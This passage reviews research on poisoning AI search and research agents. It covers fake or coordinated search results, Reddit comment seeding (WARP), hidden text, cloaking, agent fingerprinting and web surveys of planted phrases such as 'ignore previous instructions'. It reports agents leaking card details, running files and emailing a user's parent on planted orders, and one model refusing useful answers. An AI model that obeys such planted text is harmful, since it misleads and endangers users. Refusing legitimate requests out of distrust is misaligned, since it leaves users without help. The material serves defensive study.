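In the main test, only 0.8% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini had succeeded. The model had searched little, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on knowledge from training. It probably had no such knowledge of a brand-new skill, and it used the fake sources instead. A model's score on familiar subjects is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

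Claude had a perfect score, but even with clean results it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way to add skills to it was genuine. Its refusals under attack may partly reflect a general distrust of OpenClaw. It did not show this distrust in small tests with another assistant and with ordinary developer tools.

### One fake page, or one for every search

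SafeSearch, a test suite by Dong and colleagues, deliberately uses a weak attacker. The researchers added one unreliable page to the end of the agent's first list of real search results and added nothing to later searches. They tested 17 models on 300 cases in five groups, including hidden instructions and misinformation.

GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response in 90.5% of cases in a simple set-up that searches once and answers. The rate was 77.8% when the model could decide when to search, and 57.4% in a deep-research system, which breaks a question down and searches in rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool gave the unsafe response in 4.6% of cases. On average, misinformation was the most effective kind of attack and hidden instructions the least.

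SafeSearch's rates are much higher than SearchGEO's, but the two are not directly comparable. SafeSearch kept only test cases that had already worked against a small baseline model, and set them after the models' training cutoff so that the models could not rely on memory.

Extra searches made the attack less successful. When the researchers forced GPT-4.1-mini to search three times, the attack succeeded 49.9% of the time, and with nine searches it succeeded 36.7% of the time. When the model could choose when to stop, it stopped early, and the attack success rate stayed near 74% however many searches it was allowed. The later searches always returned clean results, so these findings cover only an attacker who appears once.

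According to Luo and colleagues, a single planted page often loses its effect because the agent follows up and cross-checks. In Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack they describe, the attacker instead adds one entry to the results of every query and makes the entries support one another, which raises the success rate significantly. They conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of entries planted per round, not by the total.

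Controlling an entry in every list of search results is hard. An attacker could do it by buying advertising slots, taking over a proxy that handles searches, or supplying the search tool itself. An ordinary publisher would have to approximate it with many pages. *EcoGEO* simulates this with a pool of supporting pages, from which the test system inserts the one that best matches the agent's latest query. On the live web, each of those pages would have to rank in the search results on its own.

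### True facts about a nearby question

A planted page can mislead an agent even if everything on it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University, gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film. The page answers a slightly different question, but the agent never checks for this.

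The Duke researchers took questions from four standard tests and rewrote each so that it looked similar but had a different answer. They then added accurate documents about the rewritten questions to the agent's search results. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on one test, where it gave the rewritten question's answer in 27% of its runs.

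On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. In a sample of 100 questions, both models saw the planted snippets every time, but Tongyi opened at least one planted document in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. That difference may explain much of the gap, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. In one case the extra documents raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%, because a related fact can also serve as a clue.

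A seller could use this by publishing a page that closely matches a common request, for a product that fails one of the request's conditions. Fact-checking wouldn't catch the page because everything on it is true. GPT-5 mini took 20.7% of its answers from the nearby question, and 14.3% when told to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports.

### Cross-checking when the sources are not independent

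The DeBank test and the forced searches in SafeSearch both suggest that comparing several sources works for an agent when the sources other than the malicious page are honest and cover the same point. Bi and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker supplies those other sources as well.

The researchers invented brands and planted 770 fake pages among 72,039 real ones, presenting the same false claims with three levels of support. A page either stated the claim outright, worked it into an ordinary-looking guide, or surrounded it with ratings, certificates and user reports that appeared to confirm it. The ten agents tested were worse at recognising fake evidence when it looked better supported. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more, but an agent that had already accepted a claim rarely dropped it after checking.

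SearchGEO also suggests that more searching helps only if the agent can judge whether its sources are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched more than any other model, 4.9 times per question, and still recommended the attacker's product in 9.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 2.3 times per question and never recommended it, because it identified some results that looked coordinated and answered from the rest.

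Several pages that agree with each other don't always sway the agent, however. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, an attacker published three pages that all praised the same product. The agent's report never ranked that product first when there were 18 honest pages, and ranked it first in 6% of runs when there were six. The honest pages rated all the competing products, so they contradicted the fakes. In SearchGEO, the product was invented for the attack, so the honest results would usually not have mentioned it. Fake consensus probably works best when other pages don't mention the product.

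Luo and colleagues then got around the honest majority with three fake pages. One was a sensible buying guide that agreed with mainstream advice and didn't mention the attacker's product, but said that reviewers overlook a certain measurement, which was invented. The other two reported that the attacker's product did very well on it. In most runs the agent then searched for the measurement by name, and the product came top in 16% of reports when there were 18 honest pages and 28% when there were six. No honest page mentioned the measurement, so none contradicted the claim.

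Their tests of defences show how hard it is to check whether sources are independent. A detector for planted instructions caught none of these pages. A prompt requiring confirmation from several independent sources reduced the attacker's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8%, but it made the agent miss the best product in 13.8% of runs without an attack, mostly because the agent declined to choose.

The researchers also tried marking any search prompted by a term found on only one site, and telling the agent not to let evidence from those searches decide the answer. This cut the attacker's success rate from 20.0% to 15.0% without harming normal results. When they gave the attacker a buying guide on another site that mentioned the same invented measurement, the defence reduced the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that links between publishers,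 the history of each page and the date when a claim first appeared could give stronger evidence that sources are independent, but they have not yet tested any of these.

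## Public pages that anyone can edit

An attacker who can't get a new page to rank in search results can add a sentence to one that already does, such as a Reddit thread, a wiki article or a review page. Anyone can post on these sites, so the attacker needs at most a free account.

Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, matters most here. It has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites a count in which Reddit appeared in 5.5% of Google's AI-written search summaries, more than any other source. Those summaries once advised putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. People now write Reddit posts to fool machines deliberately, which the joke's author was not trying to do.

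### Pages that keep coming back

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech (not the Arizona State team) described an attack they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). The attacker can post on public sites and use the same search engine as the agent, but can't see the user's question or tamper with the agent or the engine. So the attacker starts by searching for many wordings of one topic and noting which editable pages keep turning up.

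The Cornell Tech researchers group questions that ask for roughly the same thing into a topic cluster. A page is recurring if the agent retrieves it for at least two different questions in the cluster. If $R(q)$ is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question $q$, the count for a page $u$ in cluster $C$ is

$$n_C(u) = \big|\{\,q \in C : u \in R(q)\,\}\big|, \qquad u \text{ is recurring if } n_C(u) \ge 2$$

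Suppose a cluster holds five wordings of "how do I cancel my broadband?", and three editable pages turn up:

| Page | Questions that return it | Count | Recurring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit thread | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Forum post | 2, 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Wiki article | 3 | 1 | No |

An attacker who edits only the Reddit thread reaches four of the five questions. Editing the forum post as well adds question 5. Also editing the wiki article would add no further questions, because the Reddit thread already covers question 3.

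To see how often this happens with real pages, the researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. These agents search the web in several rounds and write a report with citations. The researchers chose topics where people value community advice and a scammer could make money, such as cancelling a subscription, picking a dating app or buying cryptocurrency. The results therefore describe searches well suited to the attack, not the average web search.

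User-generated sites supplied 17–23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and Reddit alone accounted for 54–71% of those. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page that recurred across questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in a cluster. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so an attacker who edited one of them would not need to know which of the two agents a victim used. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Comcast's internet service but only one about weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect that health authorities fill the results.

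### Retrieved, then repeated

Unlike SearchGEO, the WARP study measured both factors in an attack's success, the chance that the text reaches the agent and the chance that the agent then repeats it:

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

$E$ (exposure) is the event that the agent retrieves a targeted page and receives the attacker's text with it. $M$ (mention) is the event that the final report names the attacker's product. The formula needs no term for mentions without exposure, because the products were fictional and appeared in reports only when the agent had retrieved a poisoned page.

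To measure both parts without changing live web pages, the team built GeoStorm, a program that sits between the agent and its search service. When a real search returned a page on the target list, GeoStorm added the attacker's sentence to the end of that page's snippet. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

The inserted sentences averaged about 13 words, roughly half the length of an ordinary snippet. One read like a satisfied customer's recommendation of CancelEase, a made-up service for cancelling internet contracts. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete, archived Reddit threads. Each cell below gives the chance of exposure, the chance of a mention once exposed, and their product, which is the share of all reports that named the fake.

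| What the attacker edits | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | 61% × 51% = 31% | 76% × 49% = 37% | 57% × 38% = 22% |
| Snippets of three pages | 66% × 62% = 41% | 88% × 52% = 46% | 79% × 42% = 33% |
| Snippets across a whole subreddit or similar section | 67% × 61% = 41% | 90% × 57% = 51% | 86% × 23% = 20% |
| Three complete threads | 36% × 53% = 19% | 76% × 41% = 31% | 62% × 30% = 18% |

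The study's often-quoted range of 38–51% is the chance that a report names the fake product once the agent has retrieved the one poisoned page. The paper's introduction gives the range as conditional on exposure, and the results table confirms this in the middle figure of its top row. Across all reports, including those where the agent never retrieved the page, the range is 22–37%. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* also describes the higher range as conditional on retrieval.

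Co-STORM added the poisoned snippet to its notes every time it retrieved one, so the attacker's main obstacle was getting retrieved. OmniThink resisted better because it keeps only the few passages most similar to each part of its report. Poisoning a whole subreddit instead of one page raised OmniThink's exposure to 86%, but the chance of a mention fell to 23%, which left the attacker slightly worse off.

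The attack's success also depended on the subject. When the systems retrieved a poisoned page on alternatives to AAA, the American roadside assistance club, all of STORM's reports and two-thirds of Co-STORM's recommended the fake service. For the invented cryptocurrency BananaCoin, the figures were 0% and 30%. The researchers guess that a new towing company fits easily into a discussion of towing companies, while the model is more cautious about an unfamiliar coin.

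Another test on the Comcast topic varied the length of the text. Eight words were usually enough to get the text cited, but only 15–43% of exposed reports named the fake service. At about 21 words, Co-STORM named it every time and STORM 89% of the time. OmniThink's figures ranged from 25% to 50% with no pattern, and all of them are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests about eight exposed runs at each length.

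Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, thinks such a short text works because it matches the question. He told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that 11 to 15 words very similar to the query can be particularly convincing to a model. A marketer who knows what people ask can write a comment with similar wording.

### How far the numbers carry

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. SearchGEO found wide differences between newer models given the same fake results, so a current product might repeat planted text much less often than these agents did. The exposure figures will probably stay accurate longer, since they depend heavily on what the search engine returns for a topic.

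GeoStorm also assumed away two steps that a real attacker would face. On the live web, exposure is itself a product:

$$\Pr[E] = \Pr[\text{text stays up}] \times \Pr[\text{page retrieved} \mid \text{up}] \times \Pr[\text{text returned} \mid \text{retrieved, up}]$$

The researchers measured the middle factor and set the others to 1. They say they did not test how long planted comments survive moderation. The last factor matters most for snippets, because a search engine chooses which words of a long thread to show and may not choose the attacker's. The snippet rows in the table therefore describe cases where the attacker got lucky or used fake votes to push the comment up.

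The test on complete threads avoids that problem, because an agent that fetches the whole page gets every comment. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents read and came at the very end, the least favourable position. Even so, the chance of a mention after exposure was only 9–12 percentage points lower than with snippets from three pages. This row is the better guide for agents that read whole threads.

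The team ran one more experiment after moderators of supplement forums said they were already seeing such attacks. The researchers collected 460 questions from posts asking whether to take a substance, usually one that US regulators have not approved. In the snippets that Co-STORM read, they planted a fake testimonial from someone who had switched to a better compound, which did not exist. The agent encountered the testimonial in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports, which is 10% of all runs and 46.5% of the exposed runs. Based on the testimonial, one report stated that some users had switched and got better energy and recovery.

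Ten per cent is lower than the figure in the main test because the questions were more varied, so no single thread covered many of them. It could still be too high for supplement questions in general, because these questions came from Reddit, which probably made Reddit threads more likely to turn up in the search.

### What nobody has tested on commercial agents

OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research run their searches on the companies' own servers, so Zhang and colleagues could not insert a program between the agent and the search engine. The alternative was to post fake recommendations on the live web, which they considered unethical. The study therefore doesn't show whether either product would repeat a planted comment.

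The researchers could see only which pages the two products cited. Gemini cited user-generated sites 623 times in 5,157 citations (12.1%), and 102 of those pages came up more than once within a topic. One YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service appeared in answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's product cited such sites three times in 748 citations (0.4%). It may filter out sites such as Reddit before reading them, or it may read them and be influenced by them without citing them.

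Shanzila Ahmed, who runs ReachLLM, a company that helps brands get cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day of their creation (*Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, The Star, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the claim, and citations are easier to get than recommendations. Still, it suggests that a comment can reach a commercial product even if it is soon removed.

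### An older result: trusted sites that lead to bad ones

An attacker can also use a public page as a stepping stone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tried this in early 2025 on two products of the time, Anthropic's Computer Use and a web agent called MultiOn. The team, mostly at Columbia University, invented a luxury refrigerator so that no real shopper would go looking for it, built a website for it and wrote Reddit posts about it. The attack ran in four steps:

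1. The user asks for something ordinary, and the agent searches Google or Reddit.
2. The agent lands on the attacker's post, which contains a short instruction and a link.
3. The agent follows the link to the attacker's site.
4. The site tells the agent to fill in a credit card form, run a downloaded file or send an e-mail.

Once Computer Use reached the Reddit post, it gave up the card details, downloaded and ran the file, and e-mailed the user's parent asking for money or card details, each in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers instead gave the agent a direct link to the malicious site, in all 10 trials it refused to hand over the card details. The MultiOn service shut down before the researchers could count its failures.

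Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the page because the link came from an established site. That may be right, but the Reddit post also told the agent that following the link would fulfil the user's request, and the bare link came without that sentence. The route through Reddit worked, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because of Reddit's reputation or the wording of the post. The trials also began at step 2, so they don't measure how often an agent would find the post.

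Later work put the attack in the comment itself. *Agentic Browser Security*, published by the browser company Brave in August 2025, demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. When the user opened the thread and clicked a button to summarise it, Comet's assistant read the comment and followed its instructions to look up the user's e-mail address, request a one-time login code and open the user's Gmail.

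Brave then reported similar flaws in other AI browsers. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a Brave researcher's account, OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in its Atlas browser. Newer models also resist plain orders much better, as the Zscaler and SearchGEO tests showed, so the Columbia attack's rate of 10 out of 10 can't be used to predict how well it would work today. That resistance does little against a WARP comment, which gives the agent no orders.

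Li and colleagues recommend that agents visit only approved sites and ask the user before opening a new one. This would have stopped their attack at step 3, but it would not stop WARP, which takes place entirely on Reddit, a site most people would approve.

### Blocking the sites or filtering the text

The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran Co-STORM on all 176 questions. The agent did not search more to compensate. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations, down from 14.9. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the variety of sources dropped slightly.

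That loss in quality is very small, but the researchers argue that their measures miss much of what disappears, because the grader mostly rewards fluent writing and can't tell whether a restaurant tip came from someone who had eaten there. This seems fair for restaurants. For medical or financial questions, where a bad answer does more harm and official sources exist, the measured loss looks small enough to justify blocking. A blocklist still misses small forums, comment sections and any other editable page that nobody thought to list.

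A finer filter would remove only the planted text. Many existing filters look for high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a passage is to a language model, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. WARP's text is fluent advertising copy. In a comparison of 300 poisoned snippets with 300 clean ones of the same length, the poisoned snippets were less surprising than the clean ones, which real people had written. Three detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would throw out genuine comments first and keep the fakes.

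A language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether someone had planted it. Checking only user-generated pages would increase model calls by 7–11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33–61%. The team calculated these increases but did not measure how often the model would judge correctly.

The researchers also looked for signs of tampering in the finished report. A poisoned report was closer to the clean report for the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other. The agent had added one false sentence to an otherwise normal text. A defender also would not have a clean report to compare with.

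### Moderators as the last filter

Because agents have no reliable filter of their own, much of the filtering falls to the people who run the forums. Triedman told 404 Media that research agents in effect leave it to subreddit moderators and Wikipedia editors to judge what to trust. Most of those people are volunteers, while the attackers have money to spend. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions on Reddit, or at most about $71 each at the starting price.

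In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments, banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy because sellers were planting content there to influence chatbots (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban left one weekly thread for the whole subject (Jacobs, *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*). Moderators can watch one thread more easily than hundreds, but search engines may keep returning that single page about peptides, so a comment that slipped past the moderators there could be more useful to a seller.

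Individual fakes are hard to spot. A moderator told 404 Media about someone who posted screenshots from a peptide-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After people replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. Other accounts have long, normal-looking histories or belong to real people paid by a brand. A moderator told Jacobs that spotting them depends on recognising patterns, and that being too strict would punish honest members.

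Zhang made a similar point about the WARP sentences. A planted tip about a good restaurant reads the same as a real one, and moderators can't forbid people to recommend restaurants. Rules about where and when people may post are therefore more useful than rules about wording. ReddVisible, a marketing newsletter and so a weak source, reports that r/FoodNYC now bars brands from commenting on old posts. If so, the rule targets WARP's method, since the attacker needs an old thread that already ranks.

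Reddit said in July 2026 that its automated systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that they also cancel nearly two million fake votes a day. This helps because votes move a comment up a thread, where a search snippet or a shortened page is more likely to include it. Reddit says users saw 20% less spam, but The Star reports that as a comparison with the year before, and Engadget with the previous three months. These figures don't show how much planted text gets through. Human moderators still made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

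Marketers have adjusted too. Ahmed told The Star that Reddit had already taken down some of the posts that ChatGPT cited, and that she kept publishing new ones so that there would always be something to cite. She also said that some of her customers in niche industries had got cited by creating and moderating their own subreddits, where the seller decides which posts stay up.

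## Web pages: hidden text, cloaking and how common the attacks are

A comment on a web page is in public view, where a moderator may delete it, but the page's owner can put text where visitors never see it and can send different versions of the page to different visitors. Spammers used both tricks on search engines long before AI agents existed. The tricks also work on agents, because an agent reads a converted copy of the page.

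### What the agent reads

When a person opens a page, the browser requests it from the site's server. The server sends back headers, short technical notes about the reply, and then HTML, the code that holds the page's text and structure. The browser applies style rules that set size, colour and position, runs the page's scripts, and draws the result.

An agent's tool may skip most of those steps. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically fetch a page with a simple request and don't run its scripts. Browsing agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, open the page in a real browser. In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria sort browsing agents into those that read the page's structure, those that look at annotated screenshots, and those that do both.

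Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a survey of planted instructions on more than a billion web pages, tested four text formats that a model might receive:

- **Plain text** is the page with all its code stripped out.
- **HTML** is the page's code, including styles, scripts and programmers' comments.
- **The raw response** is everything the server sent, including the headers.
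- **A snapshot** is an outline of the page after a browser has drawn it. It is close to the accessibility tree, the outline that browsers build for blind people's screen readers.

Suppose a hotel's page contains these two lines:

```html
<p>Double room with breakfast, €90 a night.</p>
<p style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">Voted best hotel in the city, 2026.</p>
```

The style rule in the second line puts the award thousands of pixels to the left of the screen, so a guest sees only the price. A plain-text extractor deletes everything inside the angle brackets, including the style rule, so the model receives "Double room with breakfast, €90 a night. Voted best hotel in the city, 2026." Nothing marks the second sentence as hidden, and the hotel may have invented the award.

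The owner could put the same sentence in other places. The table shows what common tools usually do with it, though extractors differ and some are designed to keep a page's description or image captions.

| Where the owner puts the sentence | Visitor sees it | Plain text | HTML | Snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the edge of the screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In tiny or background-coloured letters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
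| In an element that a style rule switches off | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In a comment in the code | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| In an image's alternative text | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the page's metadata | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| In a response header | No | No | No | No | No |

The raw response contains the sentence in all seven cases. HTML also lets a lot of hidden text through, but the model can see the code that hides it. Plain text includes the hidden words without that code.

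### Showing agents a different page

A server can also send one page to people and another to machines, which is called cloaking. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the user-agent, a line in each request that names the visitor's software. ChatGPT's fetcher, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User.

The security company SPLX tested cloaking on real products in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). It built a website for an invented designer that showed ordinary browsers a harmless portfolio but sent AI tools a page calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", with made-up failures and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

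SPLX then asked Atlas to score five invented job candidates. For one of them, the server sent AI tools a résumé with inflated titles and achievements, and she came first with 88 out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors would see, she came last with 26. The other four candidates got identical scores both times, so the altered résumé almost certainly made the difference. However, SPLX sells AI security and reports only one set of scores for each version. The altered résumé contained no instructions, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing to remove.

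Attackers can also use cloaking to steal secrets. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a test in which a server showed people normal programming documentation but told agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor was tricked with each of the three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts, and newer models may be harder to trick.

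Many browsing agents use the same user-agent as an ordinary browser, so the attacker needs other clues to recognise them. Fayolle and colleagues sent six web agents, older kinds of bot and human visitors to their own test sites. They fingerprinted each visitor by recording its network address, the opening message of its encrypted connection, and the details its browser gave out, such as screen size. ChatGPT Agent was the only visitor with a 1280 × 960 pixel screen. Another agent, Skyvern, was the only one using Microsoft's Edge browser, and it reported 32 processor cores.

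A classifier that used only network addresses identified the type of visitor correctly 59.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser details alone and 99.3% with everything combined. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot, because they produced combinations of details that real browsers rarely have. However, all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers. Real visitors vary much more, so an attacker would probably make more mistakes.

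The FP-Agent study is a better guide on this point, because its 56 student volunteers used their own computers. It found that browser details were of limited use when several agents shared the same browser, and that behaviour was more revealing. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse. With these clues, the study's classifier detected all seven agents tested, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large web-hosting and security company, caught one. But a site can observe behaviour only after it has sent the first page, so an attacker could use behaviour to change that page with a script, but not to choose which page to send first.

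An attacker may also be able to identify the model behind an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) studies how to do this from the agent's actions on a page. Knowing the model would help an attacker choose wording suited to it, and SearchGEO showed how much models differ.

Cloaking depends on the attacker's server recognising a chatbot when it visits. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some chatbots fetch pages under generic names, and that many seem to use search engine results instead of visiting the site. In the latter case, the attacker would have to deceive the search engine's crawler, at the risk of losing the site's place in the index.

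The researchers ran these experiments on their own sites, so the results don't show how many criminals cloak pages for agents. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a large crawl would miss such pages, since the server could send the crawler the harmless version. Outside security research, King (2026) makes a case for cloaking pages for ChatGPT in *Quick Tip*, a post for a marketing agency. He argues that Google forbids cloaking but ChatGPT has no guidelines, and says he is concerned that competitors use ChatGPT to copy and republish a site's content.

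If a user checks the source of a suspect answer and finds nothing wrong with it, that doesn't prove cloaking. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search agents retrieve pages, found that users can't see how old or complete the information behind an answer is. Honest sites can also behave differently towards automated visitors. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) found tracking activity in AI agents' website visits that was absent from human visits.

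### Eight pages in a million

To find out how common planted instructions are, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected computers, which can find servers that no page links to.

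The search produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers recorded each match's position on the page and up to 1,000 characters of surrounding text, then grouped matches that looked alike. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches look like and applied those labels to similar matches. For many of the rest, they opened representative pages, and they read the remaining unclear cases individually. They judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only described or quoted one.

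This left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Of these, 7,887 were in response headers, where the researchers accepted every match without further checks. That seems reasonable, because tutorials aren't normally published in headers. But a header reaches the model only if the agent's tool passes on the raw response, so many agents never see about half of the instances.

Common Crawl gives the best estimate of how common the instructions are, because the other two sources were searched only for likely cases. It had 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, which an agent is probably more likely to visit.

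The researchers replaced details such as numbers with placeholders and grouped similar wordings into 363 templates. Just 54 of these accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once on each. That looks like one configuration copied to many servers, so there may be far fewer people planting instructions than there are hosts.

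### Who wrote the instructions

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users.

The researchers also sorted all the instances by apparent purpose. One instance can have several purposes, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
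|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive is probably meant as defence. A site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers is usually trying to spoil the data it collects. One example in the study adds a warning that anyone who trains a model on the site's content gives up their intellectual property. Some job adverts told AI tools to begin an application with "I AM A BOT", which lets the employer spot automated applicants.

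Few of these instances targeted the agent's user, and attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of them. Some of the others could still hurt a user, including those that promoted products and 157 that contained destructive commands.

An attacker could also take over an honest site by breaking into it or by registering its domain after the owner let it lapse. The attacker would then have the site's reputation and any remaining search ranking without much of the work of building them. The study can't show how often this happens, because its categories don't separate text added by an intruder or new owner from the original operator's. Nearly two-thirds of the pages that could be checked in the Internet Archive already had planted instructions a year earlier, so recent break-ins are unlikely to explain most of the instances.

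### How often models obeyed

The researchers tested 100 of the instructions they had found. They gave each affected page, in all four formats, to 13 models and asked for a summary, which made 5,200 runs. People then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

The study's summary compares a success rate of up to 8% on plain text with 0.2–1.1% on formats that kept the page's structure. However, the 8% applies only to the three smallest models, while the lower figures cover all 13. The table below gives a fair comparison. Its last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out runs that failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

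| Format | Instruction followed | Run failed | Followed, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect failed runs, but leaving out those runs barely narrows the gap. The comparison is still imperfect, because small models failed most often on long pages and were also the most likely to obey the hidden instructions. The researchers think the structure itself helps, since a model that sees the code can tell that someone hid the text.

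Stripping a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in that format. An instruction that survives the stripping may work more than the 3.9% of the time measured for plain text.

Model size also mattered. The three small models accounted for 50 of the 81 successful attacks, while the two closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, followed 5 instructions in 800 runs. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and then obeyed it.

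The models only had to summarise a page, and they had no tools. Obeying often meant doing something harmless, such as answering in German. The study doesn't show how often an agent that can make payments or send e-mail would follow a planted instruction.

### What companies have found

Three security teams have published examples from live websites. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages, for common phrases. They had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, search-ranking tricks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

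The number of cases Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's report gives no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or thousands. Google judged the attacks unsophisticated. Few used the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work.

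The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes what the company's researchers found on ten live sites. One page had a code comment with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and steps for sending the money. Another used metadata to send agents to a donation page. A third showed a command for deleting files in its visible text.

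Sewani calls the people behind all ten "attackers", which overstates some cases. In at least three, the text served the site's interests by refusing summaries on copyright grounds, sending readers to the site, or asking for credit. One page that asked for a secret API key (a password that programs use) also told the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking competitions, so that page may have been a puzzle.

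*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the most determined attempt. In December 2025 the company's researchers found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammers made 24 attempts on that one page, using invisible letters, text off the edge of the screen, encoded text, several languages, and a script that assembled the message after the page had loaded. They had labelled the methods in the code. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working ad reviewer.

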